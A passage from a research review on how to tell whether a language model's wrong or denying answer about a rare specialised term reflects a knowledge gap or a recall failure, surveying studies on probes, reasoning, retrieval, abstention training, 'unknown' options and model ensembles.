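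Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. Most of these diseases have one causal gene but many symptoms, and an exact comparison counts a closely related symptom as wrong. On a measure that gives credit for related symptoms, the two commercial models scored about 0.55. Their symptom lists also worked nearly as well as the expert lists in a program that ranks possible diagnoses. The models therefore had a good deal of approximate knowledge that an exact comparison doesn't measure.

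A model can sometimes recall a fact in only one direction. Pericharla and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of a sample of symptom names but never gave the right name for a code. For the Gene Ontology, it gave the right code for 33.3% of names and the right name for 17.0% of codes. The scoring required an exact match, so a synonym counted as wrong, but the model clearly knew some pairs that it couldn't produce in reverse.

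### Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or add it?

If a model answers correctly after fine-tuning, it may have learned the answer then or become better at using what it already held. Pericharla and colleagues separated some of these possibilities by training Llama 3.1 8B on 600 pairs of names and codes from each vocabulary and withholding another 600. Memorisation is the share of trained pairs that changed from wrong to right, and generalisation is the same share among the withheld pairs:

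memorisation = G_seen / N_seen, generalisation = G_unseen / N_unseen,

where G counts the newly correct answers and N all the pairs in the group. The last column shows withheld pairs that changed from right to wrong.

| Task | Memorisation | Generalisation | Losses on withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom name to code | 20.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gene Ontology name to code | 42.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
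| Gene name to numerical code | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gene name to symbol | 19.5% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Gene symbol to name | 50.5% | 24.7% | 3.7% |

Training on arbitrary codes taught the model some of those codes and almost nothing about the others. For the Gene Ontology, losses on withheld pairs cancelled out the gains. The model still got 79% of the trained symptom codes wrong, even though the training data contained each pair in five wordings and the model could go through it up to 20 times. The codes it learned appeared more often in the literature, averaging 2.5 hits compared with 0.6 for those it failed to learn.

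Fine-tuning on gene symbols generalised to withheld symbols because the symbols resemble the gene names. The model may have recalled the withheld symbols, or it may have become better at constructing a symbol from a name. Categories can also be inferred, from a drug name's ending or a word like "dermatitis". A correct answer after fine-tuning on other terms could therefore reflect either recall or inference, and a correct answer after fine-tuning on the term itself doesn't show what the model knew before.

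### How often do models fail to recall what they hold?

For facts from Wikipedia, the leading models now seem to have many more recall failures than gaps in knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. They then asked four ordinary questions without the article, two about each side of the fact (for example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" for one side and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" for the other).

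They asked for eight answers each time and calculated

g(q) = correct answers / (correct + incorrect answers).

A fact counts as stored if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that use the article, and as known if g is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models reasoned before answering, the share they could not recall fell to 11% or 12%.

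These definitions exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model that passed each question 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all four only 66% of the time. The article might also help a model work out the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess.

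Comparing rare and popular facts is more useful here, since the same standard applies to both. For Gemini 3 Pro, rarity mainly made recall harder. The model had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the stored facts, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited.

The two studies tested very different material, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the results on unused ontology codes. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, whereas some codes may appear only in the ontology's own files. The category of a rare drug probably falls between these extremes, but none of these studies measured how many such categories models have stored. Smaller models also have more real gaps. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts,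 compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

### Asking for a definition, or supplying one

The simplest follow-up is to ask "What is levamisole?" before asking for its category. If the model mentions that doctors once used it against colon cancer, it has information it couldn't have inferred from the name. If it then chooses the right category, the original problem was a recall failure or a blocked answer. A vague definition such as "a medical substance" is much weaker evidence, and a detailed one needs checking because models are also more likely to invent things when asked what a term means.

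Adding a definition to the prompt tests whether a model can use the labels when it has the relevant information. Suppose the prompt explains that vets give levamisole to sheep to treat roundworm infections. If the model now answers "drug", it can interpret the labels and does use them. But it may have taken the answer from the prompt, so this result doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge before or failed to recall it. If the model still answers "disease", missing information can't be the whole problem. For example, GPT-3.5 almost always gave the same answer about gibberish football terms, even though the prompts defined them.

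Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, offer a way to separate recall from reading. They gave a model a question with up to ten related facts, after removing any fact that contained the answer. They trained the model to add missing facts of its own, then passed the expanded list to a separate model that they kept unchanged. The additions count as a success if

M(q, c) ≠ a* and M(q, c + I) = a*,

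where M is the unchanged model, q the question, c the supplied facts, I the added facts and a* the correct answer. In other words, the second model must answer wrongly without the additions and correctly with them.

A language model reviewed the additions and judged that more than 80% contained relevant facts that could not be derived from the supplied ones. More than half contained knowledge that direct questions had failed to elicit. The experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and required special training, but the principle also applies to an ordinary prompt. A hint such as "levamisole appears in research on colon cancer" could describe a drug, a gene or a procedure. If the model adds that patients took it with the drug fluorouracil, that fact must have come from the model.

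### Naming the field

A name can have several meanings, and a model may choose the wrong one even though it can describe the right one. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models for this, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, using 49 names such as Apple and Amazon. They first checked that every model could describe both meanings of each name, such as the fruit and the company, and then asked for a property that only one meaning has, such as a founding year.

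The models chose the right meaning in 80.0% of cases without a hint and in 90.5% when the question named the type, as in "company Apple". For each model's less preferred meaning, the hint raised the figure from 74.5% to 85.1%. The researchers scored only the choice of meaning, not whether the founding year was correct.

The models had already demonstrated knowledge of both meanings, so the remaining errors can't be knowledge gaps. Some were false denials, as when Mixtral was asked for the birth date of "a person Boeing" and replied that Boeing was a company, not a person. In another test, GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, then gave the same date as the correct one. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, even when the denial sounds certain.

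Telling a model it is an expert in a particular subject is less reliable. Bhattacharya and colleagues gave GPT-4o different roles in their term-typing test. The table shows R-precision, the share of the model's top R answers that are correct, where R is the number of correct categories for an item, including the broader ones above its direct category.

| Role in the prompt | Wines | Digital evidence |
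|---|---|---|
| None beyond the task | 0.787 | 0.274 |
| Expert in ontologies | 0.749 | 0.317 |
| Expert in the topic | 0.720 | 0.242 |
| Expert in both | 0.768 | 0.300 |

Naming the topic in the prompt lowered the score for both ontologies, while giving the model the role of ontology expert helped only with digital evidence, the less popular of the two. The differences are modest and come from 131 wines and 161 items of digital evidence, so they may not hold elsewhere. Perhaps naming the topic didn't help because the prompt already listed all the ontology's labels, which made the topic obvious.

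If naming the field corrects an answer, the model may have confused two meanings of the term. Alternatively, the hint may have given the category away, because "levamisole, a term from pharmacology" suggests a drug whether or not the model recognises the name. Repeating the prompt with a made-up name helps to distinguish these explanations. If the model also classifies the made-up name as a drug, the hint alone was enough to produce that answer.

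### Forcing a choice

A model that denies a term exists can't repeat the denial if it has to choose from a list of categories. If it chooses correctly, it may have information about the term that its usual caution had hidden. Calderon and colleagues found evidence that models can recognise answers they struggle to produce. Nearly all the models were worse at recalling facts in the reverse direction. GPT-5 recalled 74% of them, compared with 82.9% in the original direction. When the models could choose from four answers, reverse questions were no harder than the original ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

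Luck is the obvious objection. If guesses are correct with probability g and the model knows a share k of the answers, its accuracy is c = k + (1 − k)g, so

k = (c − g) / (1 − g).

With four equally likely options and 40% accuracy, k, the share of terms the model knows, is 20%. But this correction fails if the model defaults to one label. If half the terms on a list are drugs, a model that always answers "drug" is 50% accurate. The formula with g = 0.25 would then estimate that the model knows a third of the terms when it knows none.

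Shuffling the options detects a habit of choosing the first option, but not a preference for a particular word. Adding equally obscure terms from other categories can reveal that preference, as it can for a whole batch of terms.

A model can also choose correctly by relying on parts of a word, as Mo and colleagues' drug tests showed. A model that chooses "drug" for levamisole may recognise only the ending. A choice between two drugs with similar endings would test knowledge of levamisole itself, though a model that failed might still know that levamisole is a drug.

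### Letting the model reason

Reasoning can help a model recall facts even when a question has no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They sampled 100 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would be correct. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it when k was large.

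Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered, although very long repetitions made the results worse. Because the added text contains no information about the answer, the improvement is unusually clear evidence that the model had failed to recall something it knew.

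The content of the reasoning helped as well. With reasoning off, Gemini named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it that list without the statement identifying the tenth king. Meaningless text of similar length didn't work. Asking a model to define a term before classifying it may help in the same way.

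But a model can also reason from an invented fact to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On one set of questions, 41.4% of the answers were correct when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Question difficulty explains some of this difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

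How much does a correction after reasoning tell us about an individual term? Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but not directly recalled, and 5% to 20% of those they apparently hadn't stored. Suppose the rates are 50% and 10%, and that the model has stored the answer for half of the terms it gets wrong. The probabilities are then

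P(stored | corrected) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) ≈ 83%

P(stored | still wrong) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45) ≈ 36%.

If a model corrects its error after reasoning, that is fairly good evidence that it had stored the answer but failed to recall it. If the error persists, there is still a substantial chance that the model has stored the answer. However, if the model has stored the answer for only 10% of the terms it gets wrong, the probability that it had stored a corrected answer falls to about 36%. Most corrections would then be guesses, inferences or facts that the storage test had missed. Reasoning is therefore a weaker test for terms that are likely to be absent from the training data.

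### Changing the wording or the language

Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the Wikipedia text with more natural ones. None of the 104 comparisons showed a significant effect, so light rephrasing is unlikely to help much. Their study didn't include other languages, but in Bombieri and colleagues' tests, translating everything except the concept's name didn't help GPT-3.5 identify the rarest concepts.

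Translating the term itself could work better for terms specific to one country. A model might classify the German legal term "Grundschuld" correctly but fail on its English translation, "land charge", if it learned the concept mainly from German texts. The correct answer for the German term would then show that the English failure wasn't a complete knowledge gap.

Translation can also add clues. The everyday German word for meningitis, "Hirnhautentzündung", literally means "brain membrane inflammation", so a model could recognise it as a disease from its parts. If the answer changes from one wrong category to another, the test shows only that the model is uncertain.

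### Looking for knowledge inside the model

Some of the information in a model may never reach its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such information with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state and estimates whether an answer is correct. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected about 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing.

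They defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a correct answer a scores higher than an incorrect answer ã:

K = (1/|Ω|) × Σ 1[S(a) > S(ã)],

where Ω is the set of all such pairs and S is the scoring method. The next table shows six answers from Gemma 2 9B about who makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe score |
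|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's own probabilities rank three of these pairs correctly, so K, the share ranked correctly, is 0.375. The probe ranks all eight correctly, so its K is 1. Across the study, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best method based on the model's output probabilities (57% more for Gemma and 14% more for Llama). Repeated sampling can't prove a knowledge gap, because in 9% of the questions the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

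A probe may still succeed for the wrong reason. It could favour "Volvo Buses" partly because the question contains the word "Volvo", just as a probe for drug categories could learn to recognise the endings of drug names. Made-up names with real endings would be a useful control. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for most commercial models.

A probe's failure is even harder to interpret. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that more than 2,000 probes across four model families got worse at separating true statements from false ones as the statements became less similar to the models' training text. A probe is therefore most likely to miss knowledge the model has when a rare term appears in an unusual prompt.

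### One term from first reply to verdict

Suppose a model says that levamisole doesn't exist, in a batch with hundreds of similar denials. The table shows invented results for a series of follow-up tests. "Dorvamisole" is a made-up name with the same ending, and each test uses a new conversation so the model can't draw on earlier answers.

| Test | Levamisole | Dorvamisole |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | "There is no such term" | "There is no such term" |
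| Definition supplied | "Drug" | "Drug" |
| Veterinary medicine named as the field | "Drug" | "Drug" |
| Choice of disease, drug, procedure or organism | "Drug" | "Drug" |
| Definition requested | "A medicine", without details | "A medicine", without details |
| Question asked in German | "There is no such term" | "There is no such term" |
| Reasoning allowed | "Drug", after mentioning worm infections and past use with fluorouracil against colon cancer | "Drug", after mentioning the ending |

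Supplying a definition shows that the model can do the task and doesn't refuse to discuss medicines. Naming the field and forcing a choice both produce the right category for levamisole, but they produce the same category for a drug that doesn't exist, so the name's ending or the hint could explain both answers. The definitions the model gives on request are equally uninformative, and asking the question in German changes nothing.

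The model distinguishes the two names only when it reasons. It could have inferred the use against worms from the name's ending, which related drugs share, but not the use with fluorouracil, which is correct and wasn't in the prompt. If the model mentions the fluorouracil use in eight of ten runs and never attributes it to dorvamisole, the best verdict is that the original reply was a false denial caused by a failure of recall.

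Other results would have changed the conclusion. If the model had given the cancer treatment as soon as it was asked for a definition, a blocked answer would be more likely, with the wording of the original question as the most likely cause. If the reasoning had mentioned only the word's ending, "drug" would still be correct, but there would be no evidence that the model knew anything about levamisole. A probe might find such evidence if the model's internals were available. Without a probe, the working assumption would be a knowledge gap.

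## What reduces fallback answers, and at what cost?

The remedy depends on why the model gave the fallback answer. If the model never stored what levamisole is, someone has to supply that information. If it has stored the information but still replies that the drug does not exist when asked to classify it, a different prompt may be enough.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost | Tested on specialised terms? |
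|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Missing information, some recall failures | Poor search results can make a model decline what it knows | Yes, on medical codes and term typing |
| Training to say "I don't know" | A habit of guessing | Fewer correct answers | No, on general knowledge |
| "Unknown" or "none of these" option | No permitted way to decline | Needless refusals in some tasks | Partly, on medical exam questions |
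| Several models together | Errors that differ between models | A higher price, and sometimes worse answers | Yes, on term typing |

None of the experiments on these remedies measured how much a model's answers vary across terms. They show effects on accuracy and refusals, so any effect on how often the same answer recurs is an inference. Answers could even become less varied as they become more honest, for example if a model replaces 20 different invented categories with "I don't know".

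### Looking the term up

In retrieval, a program searches a collection for relevant entries and adds them to the prompt. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models this way on ICPC-2, an international classification for primary care with about 1,300 categories. The test used 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a search engine for ICPC-2 codes. A program compared each expression with 73,563 labelled terms and gave the model the closest 10 to 200, along with their codes. The model had to return the best code, or an empty answer if none fitted.

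| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search results | 0.427 |
| Always taking the first search result | 0.804 |
| Best model (GPT-4.5 preview) choosing among 100 results | 0.874 |

When choosing among search results, 28 of the 33 models scored above 0.8, but always taking the first result, without a language model, does about as well. The search accounts for most of the improvement, and the best model adds only 0.07. Judging by the reported gains, GPT-4o scored roughly 0.70 to 0.74 with the search results, which is worse than taking the first result every time.

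Retrieval almost eliminated nonexistent codes, but models rarely returned the empty answer, even though none of the first ten results had a suitable code for 16% of the expressions. When de Almeida and colleagues examined the wrong answers, they found a suitable code among the search results in only 49% of cases. In another 16%, the search had missed the suitable code, and in the remaining 35%, the expression was too vague to have one. A fallback answer can therefore be harder to notice, because it may be a real code that the search happened to return. ICPC-2 mainly covers common conditions, so the scores may not hold for rare terms.

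Retrieval still has an advantage over fine-tuning on pairs of terms and identifiers. Llama 3.1 8B learned some of the pairs from fine-tuning but almost nothing about the others. Switching to a model specialised in the field is not a dependable substitute for retrieval either, because such models have had mixed results on pseudo-terms.

For term typing, a program can retrieve similar terms whose types are already known. *Alexbek at LLMs4OL 2025 Tasks A, B, and C* (Beliaeva and Rahmatullaev, 2025) gave a model the three most similar training terms and their types in the second LLMs4OL competition. It reports that retrieval improved recall by only about 1.3 percentage points. The retrieved terms show how labels are used in an ontology, but they contain no information about the new term.

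### When a search returns the wrong pages

A web search should help most with pseudo-terms, because finding nothing is evidence that a term doesn't exist. How strong the evidence is depends on how reliably the search finds real terms. In the earlier example of a list with 99% real terms, a model that recognised 90% of them would be wrong about 91% of its denials. If a search finds 99.9% of the real terms, the probability that a missing term is real falls to

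0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.01) ≈ 9%.

A search is unlikely to be that reliable for rare terms, which may appear only in a few specialised documents. It may also return pages about something else, such as levodopa instead of levamisole. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model is affected by irrelevant documents that resemble the question in wording or meaning but don't contain the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on general factual questions. "Good replies" are correct answers and justified refusals. Over-refusal is the share of questions the model could answer on its own that it declined.

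| Documents in the prompt | Good replies | Over-refusal | Over-refusal after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Ten irrelevant | 29% | 35.5% | 67.8% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 86% | 0% | 6.6% |

Giving the model one relevant document doubled the share of good replies, but giving it ten irrelevant ones made its replies worse than giving it none. A curator who adds search to a list of rare terms could therefore lose some answers the model would have got right without it.

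Zhou and colleagues reduced this loss by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the documents, and having it decline only when it seemed to lack the knowledge. With irrelevant documents, over-refusal was 28%, compared with 77% for a simple cut-off on uncertainty. This method requires the model to answer each question repeatedly, both with and without the documents.

Other work also suggests that search quality matters. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web results helped models detect false statements and left them uncertain less often, but the benefit depended on what the search found. *HalluHard* (2026) identifies niche facts as a lasting difficulty because new ones keep emerging. Neither study compared pseudo-terms with rare real terms, so the expected difference between them remains untested.

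### Training a model to say "I don't know"

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask a model every question in a training set. They add "I am sure" to the training answer if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong, then fine-tune the model on these answers. After this training, LLaMA 7B refused 99% of test questions about made-up concepts. It refused 21% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2% before any fine-tuning, although the prompt allowed it to refuse in both cases.

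These figures can't show whether the model refuses too often, because it should have refused every question in that set. On ordinary questions, Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy only for those the model answered, so a model that answered one question correctly and refused the rest would score 100%.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured this trade-off by testing a version of the method that replaces the training answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, and their refinement, CRaFT. The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B as percentages of all questions, and the remainder are refusals. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, so Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, tests whether the behaviour transfers.

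| Method | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong | Natural Questions, correct | Natural Questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66.8 | 33.2 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| Prompt allowing "I don't know" | 53.9 | 20.8 | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Refusal training | 45.4 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 19.0 | 27.5 |

On TriviaQA, refusal training removed 20 percentage points of wrong answers and 21 points of correct ones. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how selective the refusals are. Zhu and colleagues' score for this simplifies to

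S = c₂ − w₂ × (c₁ / w₁),

where c₁ and w₁ are the shares of correct and wrong answers before the change, and c₂ and w₂ are the shares after it. A model that refuses at random keeps the same ratio of correct to wrong answers and scores 0. Refusal training scored 18.8 on TriviaQA but −0.1 on Natural Questions. On unfamiliar material, then, the trained model was no better than the original model with 57% of its answers deleted at random.

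Fine-tuning itself causes part of the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, without added "I don't know" answers, also reduced correct answers on Natural Questions, from 40.3% to 21.0%. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that abstention training generalises badly to new subjects, so the training questions for specialised terms should probably come from the same field.

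Zhu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to two flaws in the training data. Similar questions can have opposite labels because the model got one right and the other wrong. The labels also don't account for the model improving during fine-tuning. In a trial run on MMLU, the model became more accurate on 69% of the questions it had mostly failed, but the training data would still have taught it to decline them. Their method, CRaFT, leaves out questions on which the model improves and selects the unknown questions on which it is least certain. CRaFT raised the score to 21.5 on TriviaQA but only to 0.4 on Natural Questions.

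The learned caution can also depend on the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model for which only half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know". When the test prompts omitted the instruction, the model did not refuse any unanswerable questions.

An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate checker to decide which of its answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Rewarding the model for abstaining when unsure brought no consistent gain, though they trained it on only 504 questions. On TriviaQA, the checker did better than a cut-off on the model's own confidence. Of every 100 questions, it let through about 26 correct answers and 4 or 5 wrong ones, while the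 cut-off let through a similar number of wrong answers but only about 16 correct ones. On Natural Questions, however, the checker scored worse than a system that always abstains. A curator can still review the answers the checker hides.

### Adding an "unknown" option

A prompt is easier to change than a model. In a later version of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" to the answer options for three small commercial models from 2026. On true-or-false logic problems, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. When a random word such as "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", the models chose it almost as often. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

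When the models had to choose true or false on the problems they had declined to answer, they got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered these problems, but the usual correction for guessing, (0.66 − 0.5) / 0.5, suggests that they knew the answer to only about a third. The original logic datasets also use "Unknown" as the correct label for statements that can't be settled, so it is an especially natural option there.

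Term typing from a list is more like the study's four-option questions, where "Unknown" had little effect. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, adding the option lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 points. It also prevented few errors, since GPT-5.4-nano got 17% of the questions wrong without it but chose "Unknown" only 2.5% of the time. Results on the two kinds of test may differ because of the number of options or the subject matter.

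A "None of the above" option addresses a different problem, which is that the list may lack the right label. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, replaced the correct answer to MMLU questions with this option. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and all 28 models they tested did worse. Replacing a wrong answer instead had little effect. The option's wording also mattered for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 32% with "None of the above" and 13% with "Answer not found".

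Training can make a model choose "None of the above" more often, but it can also lower accuracy when another answer is correct. Preference tuning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct, but reduced it from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong. Some models overuse the option without such training. *A Study on the Vulnerability of Test Questions against ChatGPT-based Cheating* (2024) found that ChatGPT was right 77% of the time when "None of the above" was correct and 48% when it wasn't. A curator should therefore test the option on terms with known categories, including some whose category is missing from the list.

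### Separate fields and checkable evidence

An output form could have separate fields for "I don't recognise this term" and "This term does not exist", so that a program would be less likely to delete a real term because the model didn't recognise it. None of these studies tested such a form, and two results suggest that models would fill it in unreliably. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had chosen "Unknown", their explanations cited the problem rather than their own ability in 95% to 100% of cases. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested questions about images and found that moving an instruction within the prompt changed the type of response, including the reason for refusing, for 21% to 32% of items.

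It would be safer to let the model fill in only the first field. A program can fill in the second after checking the current edition of the vocabulary.

Asking for evidence helps only if someone checks it. *HalluHard* reports that models often hallucinate when they make detailed claims with citations, and that better web verification can reduce this. A model without a search tool may invent a reference when asked to justify the answer "drug". A short quotation or an identifier is more useful because a program can look for it in the source.

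A closed label list prevents invented categories, but a model can still choose the wrong label from it, as the ICPC-2 benchmark showed. A stock answer such as "disease" will also pass every validity check.

### Asking several models

*DREAM-LLMs at LLMs4OL 2025 Task B* (Wiangnak, Prabhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that combined ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three models each chose a type from a closed list and explained the choice, and the fourth acted as judge. The researchers tried each model as judge. The table shows F1 scores.

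| Ontology | Test terms | Best single model | With the best judge | With the worst judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBI (biomedical research) | 87 | 0.851 | 0.908 | 0.862 |
| MatOnto (materials science) | 37 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.460 |
| SWEET (earth and environment) | 626 | 0.548 | 0.593 | 0.511 |

The gain on OBI is about five terms. Gemini was the best judge for OBI and Claude was the best for SWEET, but the researchers could know this only from the test scores. On SWEET, every judge except Claude did worse than Gemini working alone. Running all four models cost about $17, compared with about $5 for Gemini alone.

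Combining models helps when one of them has information that the others lack. On its own, Gemini assigned the wrong type to the OBI term "term imported". As judge, it read DeepSeek's explanation and chose the correct type, "obsolescence reason specification". But the judge's task was to pick from the other models' predictions, so if all three had given the same stock answer, it would have had no better option.

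Beliaeva and Rahmatullaev combined three simpler models that match each term to the label with the most similar numerical representation. On three ontologies without training examples, the combination scored 0.478, 0.420 and 0.172, compared with 0.656, 0.472 and 0.151 for the best single model. The combination scored higher only on the third ontology, where every method scored very low.

Whether models can correct one another depends on whether their errors coincide. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examines invented identifiers for SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. All the models had trouble with the same terms, but the identifiers they invented varied. Comparing the models' answers could therefore flag those terms for a curator, though it wouldn't supply the right identifier.

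Models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when they have fewer categories to choose from, but the LLMs4OL studies didn't report how often this happened. If models share a stock answer, a vote among them makes it more common, as does a majority vote over one model's repeated replies. Retrieving a definition could correct the stock answer because, unlike voting, it adds information about the term.
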